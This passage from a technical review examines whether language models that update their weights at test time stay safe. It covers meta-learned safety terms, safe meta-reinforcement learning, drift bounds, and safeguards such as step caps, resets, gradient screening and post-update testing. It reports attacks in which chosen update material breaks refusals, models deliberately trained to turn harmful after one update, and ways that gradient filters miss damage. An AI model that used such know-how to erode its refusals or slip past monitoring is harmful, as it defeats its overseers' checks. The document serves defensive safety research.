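The mask could also work in the inner loop, though they did not propose this. A developer would store the gradient of the safety loss and block every part of a lesson's gradient that conflicts with it. Suppose the lesson's gradient is (3, −2, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, 1, −4). Their inner product is −3, so an unmasked step raises the safety loss by about 3η. The mask keeps only the first entry, so the step lowers the safety loss by about 3η, but the lesson's own loss falls by 9η instead of 14η.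 Removing only the component of the lesson's gradient that lies along the safety gradient would leave the safety loss unchanged and lower the lesson's loss by 13.5η.

Both versions depend on an informative safety gradient. In a model that refuses reliably, that gradient is close to zero, and the signs of its entries may be mostly noise.

### An outer loop around reasoning

META-IR appears closer to the proposal because it has an inner loop, an outer loop and a safety reward. But its inner loop does not change any weights. Miraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *META-IR*, have the model write out an analysis of the risks in a prompt, and a tree search then explores alternative lines of reasoning. It scores each one by

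R = F(S)H + S + λI,

where H is helpfulness, S is safety, I is the quality of the analysis, and F(S) makes helpfulness count more or less depending on safety. The outer loop adjusts the model's weights to raise this score across several families of jailbreaks. All of that happens in training. In use, the model writes several candidate answers and a separate reward model picks one, with the weights fixed.

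Miraj and colleagues compared META-IR with eight baselines, including the original chat model, standard refusal training and STAIR-SFT, an earlier method that also trains the model to reason about risk. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 48.2% of the time against the original model, 28.1% against STAIR-SFT and 8.9% against the final version of META-IR. On Qwen-2-7B, the rates were 53.8%, 17.9% and 9.2%.

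These numbers are weak evidence. They have no error bars, and the gains stated in the text don't match them. META-IR's stated improvement over STAIR-SFT on the Qwen attacks is 63.7%, but a fall from 17.9% to 9.2% is an improvement of 48.6%. The second of META-IR's three rounds on Qwen had a success rate of 39.5%, worse than the first, although the text describes steady progress. An experiment described as removing each component in turn instead compares successive versions of the full method, so it can't show whether the outer loop helped. Even better evidence would only show that META-IR makes a fixed model's reasoning safer, not that a model stays safe after a weight update.

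### Safe adaptation in simulated control

For several years, reinforcement learning researchers have trained agents to adapt safely, mostly in simulated robots and simple games. These agents learn after training, and their safety constraints are precisely defined.

MESA trains a "safety critic", a network that estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, define the risk of an action a in state s as

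Q_risk(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t C(s_t)],

where C is 1 if a state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount that makes distant violations count less. A violation ends the run, so the sum is a discounted probability of ever breaking the rule. The constraint keeps it at or below a limit ε.

The method uses MAML to train the critic on recorded behaviour from several environments, so that it can adapt to a new one with only a little data. The agent then learns its task in the new environment. Whenever the critic's estimate exceeds ε, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the agent away from danger.

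The five simulated tasks were two navigation problems, balancing a pole on a cart, and making two robots walk after each had lost power in a joint. MESA reduced violations by up to half without hurting task performance. The gain was largest for the walking robots. In the navigation problems, a critic trained on all the data together did nearly as well, probably because safe behaviour there hardly differed between environments.

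Luo and colleagues assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, but they also tested some that did not. In one test, MESA's critic had trained on complete joint failures and the robot then had partial ones. MESA still had fewer violations than a critic trained on all the data together. In the pole experiment, training used poles of length 0.4 to 0.8 and the test used length 1, and MESA only matched the other methods.

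A critic of this kind could monitor a language model as it learns, but adapting the critic takes examples of failure. For one walking robot, the data from the new environment contained 40,000 recorded moves, about 2,400 of which were violations. A quarter of that data was enough, but performance suffered with an eighth. A simulated robot can commit violations without causing harm, whereas a developer would have to produce harmful answers from the updated language model in private before the critic could recognise the new danger.

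The framework of Khattar and colleagues gives a bound in place of a critic. Tasks arrive one at a time, and in each the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. The inner algorithm improves the reward when the limits hold and reduces the cost when one of them doesn't. The outer loop learns the starting policy and the step size. After T tasks with M inner steps each, the average violation is at most on the order of

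(1/√M) · √(1/√T + E_T/T + D²).

E_T is the total estimation error. D² measures how far the policies learned in each task are from the best single starting policy, so it is small when the tasks are similar.

The bound depends explicitly on how similar the tasks are. If we ignore E_T and set D² to 0.04, the second factor falls from 0.37 after 100 tasks to 0.22 after 10,000, and more tasks cannot bring it below 0.2. If D² is 1, the factor stays at about 1 throughout. A second bound, for tasks that drift over time, allows the best starting policy to change, but each task must still lie close to that policy as it changes.

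More inner steps make the bound tighter because this inner algorithm checks its constraints as it learns and corrects any violation. With test-time training, the worry is that more steps will make the model less safe. The inner loop of TTT-E2E only predicts text, so nothing in it pulls the model back toward refusing. The bound covers only the policy at the end of each task, not violations along the way.

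In the experiments, agents crossed a frozen lake with holes or swung up a two-part pendulum. Agents that started from the meta-learned policy reached higher rewards and fewer constraint violations sooner than agents with other starting points. In the pendulum task, an agent that started from a policy trained on one other task reached high rewards but did not satisfy both constraints, so a good starting point for learning a task is evidently not always a safe one.

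Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee covers every policy tried during adaptation, and it requires training on enough simulated tasks that any new one almost certainly lies close to a task already seen. The algorithm starts with ln²(δ)/δ² samples, where a smaller δ makes the guarantee more reliable. This is about 3,600 tasks for δ = 0.05 and about 212,000 for δ = 0.01. An outer loop for a language model could simulate that many documents, but measuring the distance between them is harder. In control problems, the distance measure compares rewards, costs and the effects of actions. Nobody has an equivalent for documents that would guarantee that two nearby texts affect refusals in nearly the same way.

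Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object that limits on expected cost let an agent break the rules in particular states as long as the average is acceptable. Their method instead estimates the probability that the agent never breaks a rule. The distinction matters more over longer runs, because an agent with an independent 0.1% chance of a violation at each step has a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 steps. Their agent adapts by revising its beliefs about which task it faces, without changing its weights, partly because Li and colleagues consider gradient updates inefficient for complex control.

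Enforcing a constraint inside the inner loop also makes the outer gradient, which is already difficult to compute, even harder to compute, as Cho and Sun note in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023). In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Omi, Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues present their framework as applicable to fine-tuning language models. It relies on a hand-written safeguard that monitors the agent and supplies its reward, so someone has to state the safety rule formally before learning starts.

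### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that adds a safety term to the outer loop of a language model with test-time training. Such an experiment could use an existing chat model that already refuses harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues' method adds test-time updates to models of this kind and restores the weights after each sample. A developer could train four versions of one such model.

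| Version | Task loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | No updates | Before release only |
| Ordinary outer loop | After the update | None |
| Outer loop with refusal training | After the update | Before the update |
| Outer loop with post-update safety | After the update | Before and after the update |

The comparison between the last two rows matters most. Both versions should be trained on the same refusal examples with the same amount of computation, so that any difference comes from measuring safety after the update. If the post-update version refuses no more reliably than the other, ordinary refusal training during the outer loop is enough, and the extra simulations are unnecessary.

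Each test would let the model learn from a harmless document, such as a novel, a manual or a set of meeting notes, and then give it unrelated harmful requests. The tester would repeat this after 0, 8, 32, 128 and 512 updates, with a training horizon of at most 32 updates, and try every request ten times. By the standard formula, reliably telling a 2% failure rate from a 4% one takes about 1,100 requests per version, far more than the 50 in the study by Antonelli and colleagues.

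The tester also has to measure learning and over-refusal. Running each version at several step sizes would show how much safety it loses for a given improvement on later text or on questions about the document.

The post-update version should also be compared with simpler safeguards, such as a lower cap on the number of steps, a SaLoRA-style projection, or rehearsing a few refusals after each update. If one of these preserves refusals equally well while the model learns just as much, a developer has little reason to add a safety term to the outer loop.

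## When test-time gradients differ from those seen in training

The experiment described above would cover novels, manuals and meeting notes for up to 512 updates. After release, users will give the model other texts, some of them much longer. An outer loop lowers the expected safety loss over the updates it simulated, but this does not guarantee a low safety loss for other updates.

Let P be the distribution of simulated updates and Q the distribution that users bring. Training lowers E_P[L_safe(θ′)], but users experience E_Q[L_safe(θ′)]. If the safety loss is never negative and no kind of update is more than r times as common in Q as in P, then

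E_Q[L_safe(θ′)] ≤ r · E_P[L_safe(θ′)].

With a simulated average of 0.01 and r = 20, the average in use is at most 0.2. If users cause a kind of update that never appeared in the simulations, r is infinite and there is no bound. Any protection then depends on how well the trained behaviour generalises.

Updates after deployment can differ from those simulated in training in their content, number of steps, and optimiser settings. They can also differ in whether the model wrote the text it learns from, and whether someone chose that text to cause harm. The evidence on each of these differences is quite different.

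### Unfamiliar content

The texts used to simulate deployment during training can be less varied than they seem. For pre-training, Tandon and colleagues discarded every document shorter than 8K tokens, because resetting the updating layers between documents slowed training. Unlike a single long document, a user's session might jump from an email to a spreadsheet to a piece of code.

Bakman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on unfamiliar content. They built deliberately fragile language models, using an outer loop that trained a model to behave safely at its starting weights and harmfully after one simulated update. Every simulated update used the same 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and the outer loop used the first-order approximation. The table shows the share of safe answers on AdvBench, a standard test set of harmful requests, after one update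 on various data.

| Data for the update | Fragile Llama-3.2-3B | Fragile Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| The 32 Alpaca examples from training | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 22.3% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K, a set of maths problems | 92.3% | 85.3% |

The trained response carried over to other general instructions but mostly disappeared on maths. If trained protection carries over in the same way, an outer loop that simulates only general instructions may add little protection when the model learns from maths. The model may still be safe, since an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B stayed above 97% after one update on any of these sets.

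The step size also affects how well the response generalises to other gradients. When Bakman and colleagues trained and tested another pair of fragile models with steps ten times as large, the maths problems did trigger the harmful behaviour. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), the Llama model's average score on AdvBench rose from 1.03 to 4.85. At the smaller step size, the maths gradient may have moved the weights too little in the relevant direction.

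Mistral's weaker response to other Alpaca examples looks like meta-overfitting, in which an outer loop does better on the updates it simulated than on new ones from the same source. But Dolly triggered a stronger response than the new Alpaca examples did, so chance probably plays some part. Using only thirty-two fixed examples is also an extreme case, and an outer loop that simulated thousands of texts should overfit less.

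These models learned to fail, which is probably easier than learning to stay safe, because a single change that breaks a model's refusals is enough. A safe model has to avoid every such change.

### More steps than the outer loop simulated

Suppose that the gradient of the inner loss is never longer than g and the gradient of the safety loss is never longer than G anywhere along the path. One step then moves the weights by at most ηg and raises the safety loss by at most ηGg. After T steps,

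L_safe(W_T) − L_safe(W_0) ≤ TηGg.

The table gives the results for η = 0.001, G = 0.5 and g = 1, assuming that the safety loss is the cross-entropy of a refusal and that the model initially refuses 98% of the time.

| Steps | Largest possible rise in the safety loss | Lowest possible chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.004 | 97.6% |
| 128 | 0.064 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

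This worst case assumes that every step points directly against safety. If only 1% of each step's length does, the rise after 10,000 steps is 0.05, and the model still refuses 93% of the time. If that 1% points toward safety as often as against it, the effects largely cancel, and the typical change is about 0.0005. The main concern is therefore a small but consistent push against safety. A short simulation can easily miss it, because at 1% the rise after eight steps is only 0.00004.

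The leak may also accelerate. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that real updates aren't random, and that the curvature of the training loss can bend their path toward the directions that affect safety, even if the first steps avoid them. Many people expect harmless training to rarely affect safety because safety depends on a few directions among billions, which random updates would mostly miss. For example, a random direction in a space of 88 million weights has only about 0.001% of its squared length in any given set of 1,000 directions.

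Suppose this bending acts like a constant acceleration γ. After time t, the weights have moved ½γt² in a sensitive direction. If the safety loss has curvature λ there, it rises by

½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. Most of TTT-E2E's training uses a horizon of eight steps. Going from eight steps to 128 multiplies the damage by 65,536, so an undetectable rise of 0.00001 would become 0.66. The linear bound still holds, because G is the steepest slope anywhere on the path and the slope increases as the weights move.

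The theorem describes early training under idealised conditions, including a starting model that is exactly optimal for the safety behaviour. It also applies only to models whose curvature pushes updates toward sensitive directions. This effect depends on the starting weights, so an outer loop with exact gradients and a long enough horizon could in principle reduce it.

In real models, the effect of additional update steps on safety varies. When *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* updated all the weights of Llama-3-8B on the prompt alone, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries was 0% after one step, 24% after two and 22% after ten, so a one-step simulation would have missed the problem. For Qwen3-8B with LoRA, the share was 16% after one step and 2% after ten.

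Trained behaviour can also persist for more update steps than training simulated. TAR's knowledge safeguard withstood some attacks well beyond the 64 steps in its simulations. The fragile Llama model was trained on one-step updates, and its trained response had weakened after 200 steps, but much of it remained. The model gave safe answers to only 18.5% of the AdvBench requests after 200 steps on its training examples, and to 31.7% after 200 steps on other Alpaca data.

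TTT-E2E's results don't establish whether its learning extends to texts longer than those it was fine-tuned for. Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version for each context length, so they did not test a model fine-tuned for 32K tokens on a text of 128K.

### Updates on the model's own text

The outer loop of TTT-E2E simulates learning from existing documents, but once deployed, the model also takes gradient steps on the tokens it generates, so it can train on its own mistakes.

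A model with two possible answers shows what this does. Suppose it gives a harmful answer with probability p = 0.02 and otherwise refuses, and let z be the score of the harmful answer relative to the refusal. After a harmful answer, a gradient step raises z by η(1 − p) = 0.98η. After a refusal, it lowers z by ηp = 0.02η. The average change is

0.02 × 0.98η − 0.98 × 0.02η = 0.

So learning from its own answers does not, on average, push the model in either direction. But one harmful answer moves it 49 times as far as one refusal does. In the rare session where the model gives a harmful answer, the update makes another more likely.

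When a model trains on its own answers, the average gradient is zero only if it samples them with exactly the probabilities it is learning to predict. Products often sample at a lower temperature, which favours the likelier answers. At a temperature of 0.5, if there are two possible answers and one has a probability of 80%, that answer appears 94% of the time, so on average the updates push the model further toward it. The model would then refuse even more often where it usually refuses, and less often where it usually complies.

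There is little evidence on how large these effects are in practice. The generation test by Tandon and colleagues covered only about eight updates, in models without refusal training. Tandon and colleagues also suggest that the model could learn from a filtered or rephrased version of what it has just read, which might keep misleading text from changing its weights. The filter would then be part of the update rule, and the updates would depend on its quality.

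### Changed optimiser settings

A developer who runs the inner loop can keep its settings fixed but may have reasons to change them. For example, halving the batch size in TTT-E2E doubles the number of updates for the same text. If the step size and the bounds on the gradients stay the same, the largest possible rise in the safety loss doubles too.

The fragile Llama model's safety changed little with larger steps. Bakman and colleagues trained it with a step size of 0.0001 and tested it at ten sizes up to 0.001. Its share of safe answers on AdvBench stayed between 2.5% and 8.5%. They tested no smaller sizes in this experiment, and when they trained separate models at 0.00001, the method did not work.

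TAR lost some of its protection when independent testers began the attack with smaller steps. The outer loop should therefore simulate a range of step sizes, and a developer who later changes the step size should repeat the safety tests.

### Inputs chosen to cause harm, and rare failures

The two largest models in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B, resisted prompt-only updates. But when the attacker could also choose material for the update, up to 94% and 96% of harmful requests drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries. Across all the models tested with LoRA, the average rates for two kinds of chosen material were 93% and 95%. Safe behaviour after prompt-only updates therefore did not reliably predict safe behaviour after updates on material the attacker chose.

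Even without attackers, failures that barely change the average safety loss can matter at scale. If one session in 10,000 ends with an unsafe model, a service with a million sessions produces 100 unsafe models. The outer loop may never encounter such a failure, since a run of 1,000 simulated sessions has a 90% chance of containing none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent sessions without a failure.

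### Learned optimisers outside their training range

Researchers have studied a similar problem for years in learned optimisers, which are small neural networks that compute weight updates for other networks. An outer loop trains these optimisers on short runs that use little compute, but people want to use them on long runs that use much more.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that short simulations can favour a way of learning that does poorly over longer training. They fitted learning-rate schedules for a small image classifier using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule fitted with the 100-step horizon gave a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule fitted with the 20,000-step horizon.

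The bias toward small step sizes arises when gradients are noisy and the loss is steep in some directions but nearly flat in others. Noise makes the weights jump around in the steep directions. A smaller step size quickly reduces those jumps, so it looks good in a short simulation. But it also slows progress in the flat directions, where most of the long-run improvement lies. In the paper's simplified model, the bias disappears if either the noise or the difference in steepness is removed.

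A safety term could also fail to account for slow changes. The step sizes may be too small, which would limit both drift and learning. If a developer then raises them by hand to make the model learn more, the model leaves the range that the outer loop simulated.

The bias is more serious in some settings than in others. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) found that a full horizon helped substantially on small regression datasets but made much less difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Wu and colleagues note that the bias is not a problem in few-shot learning, where the horizon is the same in use as in training.

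Larger-scale training did not by itself make learned optimisers reliable on unfamiliar tasks. *VeLO* (2022) introduced a general-purpose learned optimiser trained with 4,000 TPU-months. The optimiser did worse than conventional ones on models above about 500 million parameters and was unstable on an 8-billion-parameter language model. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) tested it independently and found that it did not outperform standard optimisers on a benchmark that was reportedly less similar to its training tasks.

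Newer designs generalise much better. In *Celo* (2025), an optimiser trained on runs of up to 5,000 steps scored 1.85 on 10,000-step runs, while a version of VeLO with the same training length scored 0.34 (higher is better). In *Celo2* (2026), Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky trained an optimiser for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tiny image tasks, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. It remained stable for 50,000 steps on a large image task and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times the size of its training tasks.

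Celo2 gets much of its stability from dividing each update by its own typical size, so the step length no longer depends on the size of the raw output. The user then tunes the step size for each new task. A model that learns after deployment could normalise its updates in the same way, which would fix how far the weights move per step and stop an attacker from increasing that distance. But the weights would also move just as far on a text with almost nothing to learn from.

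Celo2's success is encouraging but doesn't transfer directly to safety. A learned optimiser keeps receiving gradients of the loss it is supposed to reduce, so it can correct earlier mistakes. When a language model learns to predict a document, the inner loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The optimiser therefore gets no signal to correct lost refusals, and it can keep reducing the inner loss while the model becomes less safe.

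### Simulating longer, more varied and harder updates

The most obvious remedy is to simulate more of the conditions the model will meet, including mixed documents, longer sessions, several step sizes and the model's own text. A developer can add records of real sessions and keep some out of training to measure meta-overfitting. The records will still miss the newest attacks, because attackers change their inputs once they learn how the model behaves.

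Long simulations are hard even when computation is available. Tandon and colleagues found that most documents above 128K tokens in their web data were low quality, so they switched to books for long-context training. Fine-tuning their smaller models was also unstable beyond 32K tokens.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien et al., 2026) explains why learned optimizers are difficult to train for later steps. An error in one update changes the starting point for the next. If the effect of an error grows by 1% per step, it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. If it shrinks by 1% per step, it has almost disappeared by then. Common training schedules also concentrate on early steps. Celo2, for example, samples run lengths from a distribution that favours short runs. About half of its training runs are shorter than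 450 steps, and every run starts again from the beginning.

The ELO method saves a network from late in one simulated run and often starts the next run from it. Doing this too aggressively made the outer loop unstable, so early in training ELO also trains the optimiser to imitate a reliable hand-designed one. Together, the two changes improved performance on long runs and unfamiliar tasks.

An outer loop that trains for safety could also restart from weights that have already taken hundreds of updates. This suits trained step sizes and gates, which act at every step. It is less useful for training the initialisation, because a late restart skips the earlier steps through which the initialisation affects the result.

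Training on worst cases addresses rare failures that don't show up in averages. The developer could search for the documents that most weaken refusals and give them extra weight in training. But the worst document the search finds may be much milder than the worst one that exists, and attackers can search too. Worst-case training makes failures rarer, but the developer still needs limits that work when the simulations have missed something.

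### Capping steps and resetting weights

The drift bound gives a simple rule for a cap. To keep the safety loss from rising by more than ε, the number of updates must satisfy

T ≤ ε/(ηGg).

With the earlier numbers and ε = 0.05, the cap is 100 updates, or about 100,000 tokens in TTT-E2E. The developer can enforce g by shortening any gradient that exceeds it. G is harder to establish because it has to hold everywhere the weights might go. If the developer measured it only at the starting weights, where refusal training has made the gradient nearly zero, the cap would allow far too many updates.

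In practice, a developer would more likely set the cap from test results, for example at the longest horizon where the model still refused reliably. Such a cap works for texts like those in the tests. It doesn't stop an attacker who needs only a few updates. In the three-number model, a single extra step broke the safety requirement.

Resetting the weights after each session stops drift from accumulating between sessions. Without resets, fifty sessions of 100 updates each would add up to 5,000 updates, and the example bound would allow the safety loss to rise by 2.5 instead of 0.05. A reset also keeps one user's text from affecting another user's answers. But it happens after the model has answered, so it can't stop an attack that works within the session. Antonelli and colleagues discarded the updated weights after every request, and their attacks still succeeded.

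Resets also remove whatever the model learned. After T updates, the difference W_T − W_0 contains both the useful knowledge and the damage to refusals from the session, so restoring W_0 deletes both. Tandon and colleagues describe an earlier robot-control experiment in which a model learned from a continuous video stream. Keeping the updated weights improved its performance much more than resetting them did.

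A developer could save the session's documents and let the model learn from them again next time. This would restore much of the knowledge, but it would also repeat the updates that caused the damage and make each session slower to start than the last. A forgetting gate that pulls the weights partway back toward W_0 is a compromise.

### Screening gradients and testing after updates

Another safeguard compares each new gradient with those from the simulations and skips the update if the gradient's size or direction is unusual. This could catch some hostile inputs and some harmless examples that conflict with safety, but it would miss other damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that outlier gradients were enough to weaken safety, and that harmless fine-tuning could weaken it to a comparable degree without conflicting outliers in the data.

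The same study links the damage to changes in late MLP layers, which affect whether the model's internal recognition of a harmful request leads to a refusal. TTT-E2E also updates late MLP layers, so it is worth testing whether its updates cause the same problem.

Springer and colleagues raise a related objection to gradient filters and fixed projections, which consider only the current direction of the update. If the path bends later, steps that each look normal can still lead the weights into a sensitive region. A developer could also monitor the total change in the weights to catch some slow drift, but the size of that change does not reliably indicate how harmful it is.

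Screening also tends to discard what is most worth learning, because an unfamiliar document produces unusual gradients partly by containing something new. A filter that wrongly rejects only 1% of ordinary updates has a 72% chance of rejecting at least one in 128, and each rejection in TTT-E2E means the model doesn't learn from about 1,000 tokens.

Testing the updated model measures the damage more directly. The developer can test it on a private set of harmful requests, keep the new weights if it passes, and restore the old ones if it fails. The result applies only to the weights tested, so each update needs a new test.

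The number of tests grows quickly because every user's model is different. With a million sessions, 128 updates per session and 100 test questions after each update, the service would have to run 12.8 billion questions. Testing once per session cuts this to 100 million but leaves the intermediate models unchecked. The perplexity check by Antonelli and colleagues takes less compute than grading full answers, since it only needs the probabilities of a few words. Even 100 questions give limited assurance, because a model that answers 1% of harmful requests has a 37% chance of refusing all 100 in a single test.

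Safety tests of updated models also need to account for incoherent answers. Antonelli and colleagues found that standard judges overestimated attack success by up to 13 percentage points when they did not. A developer who relied on those judges would undo some updates for the wrong reason. But counting every incoherent answer as safe can hide an update that has ruined the model, so the test should also measure usefulness.

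### The cost of staying within tested limits

A developer can combine these safeguards by allowing only familiar kinds of text, stopping at the tested horizon, checking the result and resetting afterward. This is probably the safest way to release such a model now. The restrictions might barely limit an assistant that reads product manuals of predictable length.

Rules that block unfamiliar updates do more harm when the model is supposed to learn something new. Tandon and colleagues explain that test-time training can help most with unfamiliar problems, because a fixed model cannot prepare for all of them in advance. Developers are also least likely to have simulated these problems, so such rules block many of the most valuable updates.

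Long texts create a similar conflict. A million-token archive would take about 1,000 updates in TTT-E2E. If the tested limit is 128 updates, the model would stop learning after about an eighth of the archive, and it could use later text only while that text remained in its 8,000-token attention window. If the developer instead restricts the model to texts of 128K tokens, a fixed model with full attention can read them too. The fixed model is slower, but it is far better at recalling exact details and has no weight updates to make safe.
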